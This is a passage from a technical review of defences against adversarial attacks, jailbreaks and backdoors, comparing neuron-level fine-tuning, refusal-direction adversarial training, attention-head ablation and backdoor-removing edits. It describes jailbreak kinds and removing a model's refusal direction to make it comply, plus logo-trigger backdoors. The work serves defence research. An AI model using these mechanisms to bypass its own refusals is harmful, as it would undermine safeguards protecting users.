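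I-Guard, a text-classifier defence by Mamta and Cocarascu, uses interpretability methods to find the few parameters linked to adversarial errors, then fine-tunes only those to fix the errors while preserving accuracy on unaltered texts. They tested it on English and on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and report significantly better robustness and some transfer to other attacks that alter individual characters. A comparison with fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen parameters would be needed to show how much of this comes from the way I-Guard selects parameters.

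Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, made this comparison for language models. Their defence, Targeted Neuron Tuning (TNT), has four steps:

1. Give the model an attack prompt and record its answer, including the probabilities it assigned to each token.
2. Scale one neuron's activation from zero up to its normal value in ten steps, and measure how the match with the recorded probabilities changes.
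3. Keep the 100 or 200 neurons with the largest effect on each prompt, then discard those that make the list for 5% of the prompts or fewer.
4. Fine-tune the weights of the remaining neurons on 100 attack prompts paired with safe answers, and freeze all other weights.

The second step adapts integrated gradients to open-ended answers, which have no single correct label whose score could serve as m. Summing the gradients over the whole range gives roughly the change that setting the neuron to zero would cause, so the score approximates the effect of an ablation.

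The score measures a neuron's effect on the whole answer, not on whether the answer is harmful, so a neuron could score highly because it affects the reply's grammar or language. Eswar and colleagues guarded against this in their zeroing experiments by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, but TNT selects neurons using only attack prompts.

In control tests, fine-tuning random neurons nevertheless worked much less well than fine-tuning the located ones. Shi and colleagues first tested the small open model Gemma-2B and measured its safe rate, which is the share of attack prompts that receive a safe answer according to an automatic classifier. The original model's safe rate was 68.89%. Fine-tuning three random sets of neurons gave 42.52%, 72.89% and 81.93%, while fine-tuning the same number of located neurons gave 100%. In the main tests, on four models and four kinds of jailbreak,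 fine-tuning random neurons worked about as well as no defence or worse, while fine-tuning the located ones worked much better.

For sets of this size, then, almost all of the gain comes from which neurons are chosen. The control does not show whether the individual neurons matter or only their layers, because the located neurons cluster in the middle layers and the paper does not report whether the random ones came from the same layers.

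TNT also did little damage to the models. Average scores on five general benchmarks fell by at most 2.7 percentage points, and the defended models refused between 1.75% and 8.25% of harmless requests. Zeroing rows damaged Eswar and colleagues' models far more, though the tests were different. Fine-tuning can adjust a neuron that has several functions, whereas zeroing removes all of them.

### Universal and interference neurons

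Shi and colleagues also asked whether different jailbreaks exploit the same neurons. They compared three kinds in Gemma-2B: prompts that hide the request in nested fictional scenes, prompts that distract the model with another task, and translations into Chinese. The first two shared 45.6% of their neurons. The translations shared only 26.9% and 28.9% with the other two, and their wording was also the least similar to the others. These results fit the idea that similar attacks use similar neurons, but three comparisons are too few to establish it.

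136 neurons were common to all three attacks, and another 1,399 appeared for only one attack. The team fine-tuned the shared neurons and, separately, a random sample of 136 of the others. The table shows the safe rates.

| Neurons fine-tuned | Nested fiction | Distraction | Chinese translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.04% | 58.85% | 76.00% |
| 136 shared by all attacks | 96.35% | 93.08% | 100.00% |
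| 136 specific to one attack | 84.23% | 65.19% | 72.00% |

Shi and colleagues call the shared neurons "universal". They take the weaker result in the last row as a sign of "interference neurons", which hinder safety training when a developer fine-tunes them indiscriminately.

A simpler explanation is that most of the training went into neurons that TNT would not have selected for the attack, since on average only a third of the neurons in the mixed sample belong to any one attack. The safe rate fell in only one case, from 76% to 72%. All scores for the Chinese prompts are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of 50, so the fall may amount to two answers. Interference could be tested directly by fine-tuning the shared neurons together with some of the others and checking whether the safe rate drops below 96.35%, 93.08% and 100%.

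The shared neurons are clearly good ones to fine-tune. It is less certain whether they have anything to do with attacks, because neurons that strongly affect every answer would also appear on all three lists. Running the same attribution on harmless prompts would settle this.

### Simulating an attack inside the model

A diagnosis can also restrict the attack instead of the update. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, start from the direction behind a language model's refusals, mentioned in the previous section. To find it at a given layer, they take the average activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones. Let r̂ be the result, scaled to length 1. The following operation makes a harmful request look harmless along this direction:

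$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h+\bar r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The second term removes the component of the activations h along r̂, and the third replaces it with the average component for harmless requests. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (1, 2) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the example direction from the first section. The component along r̂ is 2.2, and removing it leaves (−0.32, 0.24). If the average component for harmless requests is 0.5, the third term adds (0.3, 0.4), giving (−0.02, 0.64).

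Yu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have much the same effect. They tested four kinds of jailbreak on three open models and found that successful prompts moved the activations away from r̂ far more consistently than chance would explain. They then used activation patching to restore the component along r̂ to its usual level for harmful requests while the models processed successful jailbreaks. The attacks mostly stopped working, which is good evidence that they depend on the change in that component. The models' scores on general benchmarks hardly changed with the component fixed at that level, so they were not refusing everything.

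Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT) builds this operation into fine-tuning, without the third term:

1. Every four training steps, recompute the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because training changes the activations.
2. For each harmful request, remove the component with a probability of one half, in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse the request in either case.
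4. Train it to answer harmless requests normally.

If ℓ is the loss on the wanted answer, H the activations and R the component along the refusal direction, the training loss is

$$L=p\,\ell(x,H-R)+(1-p)\,\ell(x,H)+\ell_{\text{harmless}},\qquad p=0.5$$

During training, ReFAT often ablates the most obvious sign of a harmful request, so the model learns to recognise these requests by other signs. No ablation is used after training. ReFAT uses the diagnosis to design the simulated attack, but not to choose which weights to change. It trains LoRA updates in all the linear layers.

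The experiments compared the method with two others. Refusal training used the same requests and answers but did not remove the component. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the numbers that represent the input tokens, and uses gradients to search for a harmful change instead of using a known direction. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the four kinds of jailbreak.

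| Model | No defence | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 27.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 12.0% | 9.2% |

Refusal training alone accounts for more than half of ReFAT's gain on Mistral-7B, about a third on Gemma-7B and none on Llama-3-8B. The rest comes from training under a simulated attack. CAT, which searches for its perturbation, achieves much of this too, and ReFAT is only 1.4 to 8.7 points better. The direction may not explain all of that difference, because CAT also perturbs a different part of the model and uses a different loss. The diagnosis is useful mainly because it provides an attack that needs no search.

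Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the component approximates the worst possible perturbation. They tested this by ranking the refusal direction against 99 random vectors of the same length, and directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This test is easy to pass, because random perturbations are usually far weaker than computed ones. A stricter control would train the model with random directions in place of r̂, or compare r̂ with the result of a gradient search.

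ReFAT's most striking result was against direct removal of the refusal component, which succeeded 53.3% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B and 10.4% after ReFAT. This improvement was to be expected, because ReFAT's training uses nearly the same operation. Some of the jailbreaks that still worked made the model respond in another language or in slang. The team had computed the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using more varied ones.

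### Attacking a pruned copy

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use a diagnosis to make the attack easier to compute. They start from latent adversarial training, which runs PGD on a model's internal activations instead of its input. Their models are language models with an added classification layer, trained for tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Each round of training works as follows:

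1. Rank the neurons in the feed-forward layers by gradient attribution on clean texts, using absolute values. (The team does this in advance.)
2. Make a copy of the model without the lowest-ranked 25%.
3. Run PGD on the copy to find a harmful change to the activations.
4. Apply that change to the full model.
5. Train a small module in the full model to correct the effect.

The module leaves the model's own weights frozen. It acts on the activations h at one layer:

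$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions. The module replaces the values of h along these directions, Rh, with the learned values Wh + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. It adds between 0.0066% and 0.0203% of the model's parameters.

The attacks in the tests append tokens to the text, and the classifier predicts from the last token. Correcting only that token is not enough, because attention heads in later layers also use the disturbed activations of earlier tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, extending the correction from one token to 20 reduced the success rate of a gradient-guided attack from 61% to 26%. Corrections in the last layers worked poorly. He and colleagues found the best layer and number of tokens by trial rather than from the diagnosis.

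They did test the diagnosis with random neurons. The table shows how often the gradient-guided attack succeeded against Pythia-1.4B after different kinds of training.

| Update | Model attacked during training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97% |
| All weights | Full model | 14% |
| Small module | Full model | 26% |
| Small module | Copy without the 25% lowest-ranked neurons | 33% |
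| Small module | Copy without a random 25% | 95% |
| Small module | Copy pruned by differences in activation | 97% |

Locating makes a difference of 62 points compared with random pruning, but it makes the defence seven points worse than attacking the full model, which requires no locating. Locating therefore reduces the computation needed for a given level of protection without adding protection. Restricting the update makes the defence another 12 points worse. All these attacks targeted the full defended model, so the evaluation is more demanding than a static one.

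It is also doubtful whether the ranking finds neurons specific to attacks. He et al. compute it from clean texts and the ordinary loss, so it favours neurons that matter to the classifier in general. Removing many of these neurons makes the copy a poor model of the original, and perturbations computed on the copy may not transfer. Even with the better ranking, pruning half the neurons raised the attack's success rate to 89%.

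### What locating adds to fine-tuning

The next table places the five methods by the three questions from the second section.

| Method | Attack data | Diagnosis | Weights that change | Causal claim about those weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elytra | Stored adversarial images | None | LoRA updates in most parts of the network | No |
| I-Guard | Altered texts | Parameters behind adversarial errors | A small fraction | Yes |
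| TNT | Attack prompts with safe answers | Neurons that shape answers to attacks | 113 to 1,024 neurons | Yes |
| ReFAT | Harmful requests with altered activations | Refusal direction | LoRA updates in all linear layers | No, only about the attack |
| Circuit-guided training | Altered activations | Neurons that affect the loss | A module at one layer | No |

The causal claim is most direct in I-Guard and TNT, which change the same units they locate. TNT's results with random neurons support that claim, but a developer who wants a small update would be more likely to use LoRA than to train random neurons. Shi and colleagues compared TNT with LoRA using equal numbers of trained parameters. Averaged over all four jailbreaks, TNT did better on every model.

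Much of this advantage on the larger models arises because only answers in Chinese counted as safe on the Chinese prompts. Llama-2-7B usually answered in English after LoRA training and scored 0%, even when it refused. The table therefore gives the average safe rate on the other three jailbreaks, for the largest update on which the team compared both methods.

| Model | No defence | LoRA | TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
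| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.4% | 62.6% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 66.1% | 77.1% | 98.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36.9% | 95.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

On the two larger models, LoRA did as well as TNT without locating which parts of the network to change, except with the smallest updates, where TNT led by about nine points on Llama-2-7B and four on Llama-3-8B. TNT's lead on the two smaller models is large, but it may come partly from the training settings, because both methods used the same learning rate and LoRA usually needs a higher one than direct fine-tuning.

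The two controls are compatible. If a developer can change only a few hundred neurons, the choice of neurons matters greatly. LoRA spreads a similar number of trained values across the network, and with enough of them, training on attack data can produce a suitable update by itself.

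## Experiments that run both kinds of defence on the same network

The defences described so far are hard to compare because each team chose its own networks and attacks. Two studies each apply both editing and retraining to the same network. The first uses text classifiers and finds that the better method depends on the data set. The second uses image classifiers with backdoors and finds that editing works far better.

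### Two attention heads against retraining

Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off attention heads in their toxicity classifiers, which was the second section's example of editing, and also retrained the classifiers. They fine-tuned two pre-trained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains statements about minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3.

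The attack adapts PGD to text, following Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. It uses the gradient of the victim model's loss to change the numbers that represent each token, then picks the nearest real tokens. In one example, replacing "observations" with "terms" in an insult made a classifier label it non-toxic. In another, changing "USA" to "us" in a harmless complaint about immigration rules made a classifier label it toxic.

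The team attacked 7,400 texts per classifier, kept the successful attacks, and ablated each of the 144 heads in turn on those texts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this recovered.

| Classifier | Attack success | Most vulnerable head | Gain from zeroing it | Gain from zeroing the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 67.9% | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 32.6% | Layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
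| BERT, ToxiGen | 69.1% | Layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 60.8% | Layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 | 38.9 |

The team compared zeroing the two most vulnerable heads with two retraining methods. One was the fast gradient method (FGM), a form of adversarial training that computes each perturbation in a single gradient step. The other was data augmentation, which enlarges the training set. The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the adversarial texts.

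| Defence | Jigsaw | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| Two heads zeroed | 73.14% | 29.78% |
| Adversarial training (FGM) | 69.01% | 38.67% |
| Data augmentation | 59.09% | 58.89% |

Clean accuracy differs little between editing and adversarial training here. The undefended classifiers scored 93–95% on Jigsaw's natural mix of comments, and suppression lowered this by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. After adversarial training, RoBERTa scored 94.89% on Jigsaw, and its accuracy on ToxiGen rose from 85.98% to 86.90%.

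Suppression's lead on Jigsaw is small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 242 texts, so the difference between 73.14% and 69.01% would be ten texts. The ToxiGen percentages are consistent with a test set of 450 texts, which would mean that data augmentation classified 131 more texts correctly than suppression did.

The result for adversarial training also depends on when training stops. RoBERTa reached 69.01% on Jigsaw after one pass through the data, fell to 12.40% after the second, and stayed between 23% and 32% from the fourth to the tenth. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report the result from the best pass, which they apparently chose using the same test texts. A defender without those texts could easily have stopped at a much worse point.

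### What the adversarial accuracy measures

The undefended classifiers have near-zero accuracy because the pool contains only successful attacks. The attack on RoBERTa failed for most Jigsaw texts. With an attack success rate of 32.6% and a clean accuracy of 93–95%, RoBERTa must still have classified between 60% and 67% of all 7,400 texts correctly under attack. The 73.14% after suppression is therefore the share of known failures that the edit corrected, not a robust accuracy as defined in the first section.

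The adversarial texts were also all made against the undefended classifiers, and the study reports no new attack on the edited or retrained ones. This static evaluation overstates how well both editing and retraining work, by amounts nobody has measured, so new attacks could change how the defences rank.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga checked whether their diagnosis applies to other texts by choosing the heads on one half of the adversarial pool and testing them on the other. On the second half, zeroing RoBERTa's top-ranked head gave 71.61% accuracy on Jigsaw. The ranking is therefore unlikely to have merely fitted particular texts, although both halves came from the same attack on the same weights.

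Another experiment in the study shows how misleading it can be to test a network on old adversarial texts. The team gave the ToxiGen texts that had fooled RoBERTa to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights. Only 8.3% of them turned a correct answer into a wrong one, whereas a direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 80.45% of texts. This gap could be smaller for an edited network, because it differs far less from the original than Llama Guard 2 does from RoBERTa.

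### One bottleneck or many routes

The study attributes the reversal between the data sets to how much each classifier relies on a single attention head. On Jigsaw, much of the computation seems to pass through one head in layer 6. Zeroing that head lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy from 79.88% to 68.30% on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. On ToxiGen, zeroing any single head lowered accuracy by no more than about half a point. On this explanation, an attack on a Jigsaw classifier would have to act through that one head, where a small edit can stop it. An attack on a ToxiGen classifier could act through many parts of the network, so the defence needs retraining.

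The clean ablations support the first half of this explanation. The attack results fit it less well, because the most vulnerable head is the same on both data sets, as the first table shows. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the bottleneck is a property of the architecture and that Jigsaw puts more load on it. But the two RoBERTa classifiers started from the same pre-trained weights, as did the two BERT classifiers, so the bottleneck could come from those particular weights instead. Testing a separately pre-trained copy of either model would show whether it does.

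The explanation fits Llama Guard 2 less well. It predicts many routes on ToxiGen, but zeroing just one of the model's 1,024 heads raised accuracy on adversarial texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, and zeroing four more raised it only to 43.5%. The attack did not depend on the heads that mattered most for clean texts, since none of the top ten were among the ten most vulnerable to the attack.

The gains from individual heads aren't additive either. Zeroing the five heads one at a time recovered between 20.4 and 37.3 points each, but zeroing them together recovered 40.2. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of ablation studies, reports that heads are both specialised and highly redundant, and that their effects are not simply additive. Ranking heads individually can therefore make a weakness look concentrated when several heads contribute to the same errors.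 The same pattern would appear if each of the five heads pushed the classifier towards the same label, since removing any one would correct many of the same misclassifications.

### A push towards "non-toxic"

A classifier can recover accuracy on its failures without becoming more robust if most of them have the same correct label. Of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts that the team attacked, 92.1% were non-toxic. A successful attack on a non-toxic text makes the classifier answer "toxic", so an edit that makes it give that answer less often would correct many of these errors.

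Furniturewala and Zubiaga argue that the vulnerable Jigsaw heads detect the toxic class. To test this, they zeroed the top two heads and varied the share of toxic texts in the test sets. The table gives the changes for RoBERTa in percentage points, with negative costs indicating improvements.

| Toxic share | Jigsaw: clean cost | Jigsaw: adversarial gain | ToxiGen: clean cost | ToxiGen: adversarial gain |
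|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.67 | 87.06 | 2.35 | 27.30 |
| 30% | 10.87 | 67.59 | 1.33 | 29.67 |
| 50% | 19.53 | 48.56 | 0.45 | 32.67 |
| 70% | 27.93 | 29.58 | −0.22 | 35.47 |
| 90% | 36.88 | 9.90 | −1.03 | 38.35 |

These averages are enough to work out what happened to each class. If a share r of the texts is toxic, the overall gain is

$$G(r)=(1-r)\,G_{\text{non-toxic}}+r\,G_{\text{toxic}}$$

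For Jigsaw, the first and last rows give 0.9 G_non-toxic + 0.1 G_toxic = 87.06 and 0.1 G_non-toxic + 0.9 G_toxic = 9.90. Solving these equations gives a gain of about 97 points on non-toxic texts and almost zero on toxic ones. The rows in between fit these values to within a fraction of a point. BERT's gain on Jigsaw is also confined to non-toxic texts, at about 74 points.

The pattern is similar on unaltered comments. By the same calculation, zeroing the two heads raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 3 points on non-toxic comments and lowered it by about 41 points on toxic ones. The classifier caught a little over 60% of toxic comments before the edit, judging by its accuracy on the balanced and natural test sets, and would catch only about 20% afterwards. The loss looks negligible on Jigsaw's natural mix because so few of the comments are toxic.

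Always answering "non-toxic" would in fact beat the edit on this pool. The edited RoBERTa got about 97% of the non-toxic adversarial texts right and virtually none of the toxic ones, whereas a constant answer would get all of the non-toxic ones right. This also explains why zeroing more heads soon stops helping. On the held-out half of the pool, accuracy rose from 71.61% with one head to 76.90% with three, and then only to 76.99% with five. If nearly all the corrected texts are non-toxic, accuracy can't rise much above their share of the pool, which these figures put at roughly three-quarters. (Toxic texts are more common in the pool than among the 7,400 because the classifiers failed on them more often.)

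The main threat to a moderation system is someone who disguises an insult to get it past the filter. On Jigsaw, the edit gives no measurable protection against this and also lets many undisguised insults through.

Independent work makes it plausible that single heads act this way. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as misleading cues in film reviews and found specific attention heads that respond to them. Those heads push the classifier towards a label before it has processed the whole review.

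The bottleneck explanation could still be correct. If most evidence of toxicity passes through one head, removing that head would change many answers, but it wouldn't necessarily make them more reliable.

On ToxiGen, the same calculation gives gains of about 26 points on non-toxic texts and 40 on toxic ones, while clean accuracy changes by less than 3 points on either class, so the push towards one label is not the main effect. The 29.78% on ToxiGen is therefore better evidence of a real repair than the higher 73.14% on Jigsaw, though confirming the repair would still require a fresh attack.

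The mix of classes also accounts for much of the difference between Jigsaw and ToxiGen that the bottleneck was meant to explain. Suppression does 43 points better on Jigsaw than on ToxiGen in the main comparison, but only 16 points better with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. Without separate results for the two classes after retraining, we can't tell whether suppression would still beat adversarial training on a balanced Jigsaw pool.

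The same problem affects the study's findings on fairness. When the team zeroed BERT's top two heads on Jigsaw, accuracy on adversarial comments rose by 49.7 points for comments about Black people and by 90.0 points for comments about Hindus. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute such differences to bias encoded in individual heads, but the differences could also arise if toxic comments made up a larger share of the failures for some groups than for others.

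### Repairing a backdoor with one pair of images

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared editing with fine-tuning on backdoored image classifiers. They blended a half-transparent Firefox logo into 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.1% of the ImageNet ones, and labelled those images as the first class. A ResNet-18 trained on these data assigned most images with the logo to that class.

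The defender has one or more pairs of images, each consisting of an image with the logo and a cleansed version without it. The method then works as follows:

1. For every layer, use integrated gradients to measure how much each of its outputs contributes to the difference between the network's answers to the two images.
2. Combine these contributions with the direction in which an edit would change the layer, and select the layer with the highest score.
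3. Edit that layer so that it responds to the image with the logo as it does to the cleansed one.
4. Measure accuracy on ordinary data. If the total loss is below 3 points, keep the edit and return to the first step. Otherwise, discard it and stop.

The loop also ends once the gap between the two answers is small enough. In each layer, the contributions add up to the difference between the two answers, so their sum can't show which layer to change. The second step therefore needs the direction of the edit.

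The edit is a rank-one update, like the one in the section on editing, but with a correction that protects ordinary inputs:

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

Here k is the layer's input activations for the image with the logo, and Λ is a vector chosen to bring the layer's output close to its output for the cleansed image. The matrix C records how strongly the layer's inputs are usually active and in what combinations. Multiplying by C's inverse makes the edit rely on inputs that usually have low activations.

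Suppose a layer has two inputs whose squared activations average 4 and 0.25, so that C has these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The logo produces the pattern k = (1, 1), and a clean image produces (2, 0). Without the correction, both patterns have the same overlap with k, so the edit would change the layer's response to both equally. The correction replaces k with C⁻¹k = (0.25, 4), which has an overlap of 4.25 with the logo's pattern and 0.5 with the clean image's. The edit then changes the response to the clean image only about 12% as much as the response to the logo.

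The table shows clean accuracy and the attack success rate. The "last layer" edit skips the search for a layer, while the "located layers" edit uses the full method.

| Defence | Image pairs | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
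| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Edit, last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Edit, located layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Edit, located layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

With a single pair, editing removed the backdoor almost completely, while fine-tuning left most of it in place. Even with 20 pairs, fine-tuning did worse than editing did with one.

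Most of this advantage comes from how the edit changes the weights, not from which layer it changes. Fine-tuning changed only the last convolutional layer, apparently the same layer that the last-layer edit changed. With one pair on CIFAR-10, the last-layer edit reduced attack success to 2.57%, while fine-tuning reduced it to 73.07%. Locating the layer to edit, instead of using the last one, lowered attack success by only another 1.2 points. On ImageNet, locating the layer lowered attack success by 1.4 points but also reduced clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

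Locating the layers to edit mattered more with a different trigger, a phoenix logo. On ImageNet, with one pair, fine-tuning reduced attack success from 78.24% to 77.45%, editing the last layer reduced it to 15.24%, and editing the located layers reduced it to 6.15%.

Yang and colleagues also tested the search by editing every candidate layer of 12 networks separately and ranking the results. The method's first choice was the best layer in nine of the 12 networks, including eight of the ten ResNets and one of the two networks of another design. This is a better record than Hase and others found for facts in language models, probably because this score estimates the effect of the edit itself.

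The fine-tuning updated one layer on at most 20 image pairs, so the comparison provides little evidence about full retraining. This fine-tuning is a mixed defence, as defined in the second section. A-ClArC, a stronger alternative that adds a module to compensate for the unwanted pattern, reduced attack success to 6.32% on CIFAR-10 and 8.73% on ImageNet with 20 cleansed images. It was still less effective than the edit, but came much closer than fine-tuning did.

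The edit also uses more data than the one pair of images. Estimating C requires activations from many images, and the accuracy check requires a labelled data set. Most importantly, the defender must already have found an image that contains the trigger and be able to produce a clean version of it.

Testing a repaired network with the original trigger is more realistic than testing a classifier with old adversarial texts, because a backdoor attacker has to commit to a trigger during training. The team also planted logos in five positions and repaired the network with a single image that had the logo at the bottom right. Attack success fell from more than 99% at all four positions tested to 6.36% at the bottom right and between 8.95% and 9.47% at the other three. Since the network had learned all of these positions as triggers, the edit must have affected more than the exact pattern in that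 image.

The same method reduced a weakness that no attacker had planted. In a collection of skin images, coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions, so a classifier had learned to treat the patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Its accuracy on benign images was 26 points higher with patches than without. Editing with ten cleansed images cut the difference to 1.5 points, while fine-tuning with ten cut it only to 21.

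Yang and colleagues excluded ordinary adversarial examples from their experiments because, they argued, such attacks often require full access to the network. The method would be difficult to extend to these attacks, since each edit corrects the response to one known pattern and the attacks compute a new pattern for every image.

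## Whether editing is cheaper than retraining

An edit based on a single pair of images removed a backdoor almost completely in the previous section, whereas adversarial training attacks every training image again in every epoch. Contrasts like this support an efficiency argument for editing:

1. Retraining requires the defender to generate attacks and update every weight.
2. An edit changes few units and needs few examples.
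3. Finding those units is cheap.
4. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the defender saves the difference again each time.
5. Editing is therefore cheaper than retraining.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga criticise existing defences for requiring continuous retraining as attacks evolve, and call switching off attention heads a "zero-cost intervention". Switching off a head takes almost no computation, but finding the right one in their BERT classifier for Jigsaw took about two million runs of the network.

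### What each attack step adds

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes the gradients. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, half of it for the gradients of the activations and half for those of the weights. An ordinary training step on one example therefore costs 3 forward passes. If the defender first attacks the example with K steps of PGD, each with its own forward and backward pass, the total is

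$$C(K)=3K+3=3(K+1)$$

Adversarial training with K attack steps needs K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the factor is 8. Because the attack changes only the input, it doesn't need the weight gradients, and software that skips them reduces the computation for each attack step from the equivalent of 3 forward passes to 2. The factor for seven steps then falls to 5.7.

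*Improving the Affordability of Robustness Training for DNNs* (Gupta, 2020) reports that adversarial training increased training time by a factor of 6 to 7, from 1.1 to 6.8 hours on ResNet-50 and from 2.2 to 14.7 hours on WRN-28-10.

Generating attacks takes more than 80% of the computation in adversarial training when each attack uses seven steps. A defender can avoid most of that computation without editing anything. Data-centric Robust Learning, for example, generates its adversarial examples once, before training, and needs one-fiftieth as many as standard adversarial training.

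### Why small updates save little

Reducing the number of weights updated cuts computation by a much smaller proportion. He et al. trained only 0.0118% as many parameters as their language models contain and computed the attacks on a pruned copy. Compared with latent adversarial training of all the weights, this reduced the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, and the resulting models were less robust.

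Freezing weights saves little computation because frozen weights still take part in every forward pass, and gradients still have to pass back through them. He et al. estimate that an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. The training step takes the remaining third, and roughly a third of that goes on weight gradients, so freezing nearly all the weights can save only about 11% of the total. Removing a quarter of the neurons from the attacked copy saves about 20%, and the two savings together come close to the reported figure.

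Zeroing a head or applying a rank-one update needs no training loop, so these limits don't apply. The work required depends mostly on how the defender finds the unit to edit.

### Counting the passes for a toxicity classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga's study gives enough detail to compare the compute needed for editing and retraining. For BERT on Jigsaw, they ablated each of 144 heads on 10,000 clean texts and on the 5,026 texts that the attack had successfully altered. Including one run of the intact classifier, this took 145 forward passes per text. Their adversarial training ran for ten epochs on 50,000 texts with a single attack step, which took as much compute as 6 forward passes per text, 3 to compute the perturbation and 3 to update the weights.

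| Operation | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation on clean and attacked texts | 145 × 15,026 | 2.2 million |
| Ablation on attacked texts only | 145 × 5,026 | 0.7 million |
| Gradient attribution on attacked texts | 3 × 5,026 | 0.015 million |
| Original fine-tuning, three epochs | 3 × 3 × 50,000 | 0.45 million |
| Single-step adversarial training, ten epochs | 10 × 6 × 50,000 | 3 million |
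| Single-step adversarial training, three epochs | 3 × 6 × 50,000 | 0.9 million |
| Seven-step adversarial training, ten epochs | 10 × 24 × 50,000 | 12 million |

The calculation assumes that all texts are equally long, that every ablation needs a complete forward pass, and that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. On these assumptions, the full search for heads takes about a quarter less compute than ten epochs of adversarial training, but almost five times as much as the fine-tuning that produced the classifier. The defender can skip most of the clean runs, because the ranking of vulnerable heads uses only the attacked texts. The defender then needs clean texts only to check the few heads selected.

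Even this search, which takes less compute, loses most of its advantage if training can stop early. BERT's accuracy on the adversarial Jigsaw texts peaked after three epochs, which took 0.9 million passes. RoBERTa's peaked after one epoch, or 0.3 million passes. Ablating RoBERTa's heads on its 2,415 attacked texts took 0.35 million. But the defender may have to train for longer to confirm that accuracy has peaked.

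The count also excludes the attack used to generate the adversarial texts. It ran for up to ten iterations on 7,400 texts, which adds up to 0.22 million passes, plus the runs of a second language model that proposes replacement words. Locating requires these texts, whereas single-step adversarial training computes its own perturbations. However, ablating a head in layer 9 leaves the first eight layers unchanged, so storing their activations could save nearly half of the computation used for ablation.

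All these amounts of computation are small in absolute terms. If each text has 128 tokens and each token requires two operations per weight, three million passes through a network of 110 million weights take about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations. This would take about seven minutes at 200 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for the H100 processors that the team used. For a classifier of this size, the engineer's time probably matters more than the computation.

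Computation matters more with larger models, where exhaustive ablation can take more of it than retraining. Llama Guard 2 has 1,024 heads, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga limited the search to 1,000 attacked and 500 clean texts, or about 1.5 million passes. With as many texts as for BERT, the search would have taken 15.4 million passes, five times as many as ten epochs of single-step adversarial training on the same model. Each pass also takes far more computation in a model with 8 billion weights.

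Gradient attribution avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate run for each unit. In the BERT example, it takes 48 times less computation than ablation on the same texts. It is only an approximation, so the defender should check its results by ablating a short list of candidates.

### Costs that recur

As new attacks appear, editing continues to need less compute than retraining only if each attack would otherwise require another training run. In the BERT example, attacking the texts and ablating every head takes about 0.95 million passes. Three rounds of this use about as much compute as ten epochs of single-step adversarial training. With gradient attribution, it would take about 12 rounds to use that much. If one training run protects against all of these attacks, retraining needs less compute beyond that point.

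Finding which part of a network to edit usually requires attack data, as retraining does, so the defender has to collect or generate examples of each new attack either way. Adversarial Neuron Pruning avoids this for backdoors because it needs only clean images. The defender also has to test the network with a new adaptive attack after every edit.

An edit may stop working after the next ordinary update of the network, because further training can move the weakness to other units, and the defender then has to locate it again. An earlier diagnosis may be reusable, since the most vulnerable attention head was the same in both BERT classifiers and in both RoBERTa ones.

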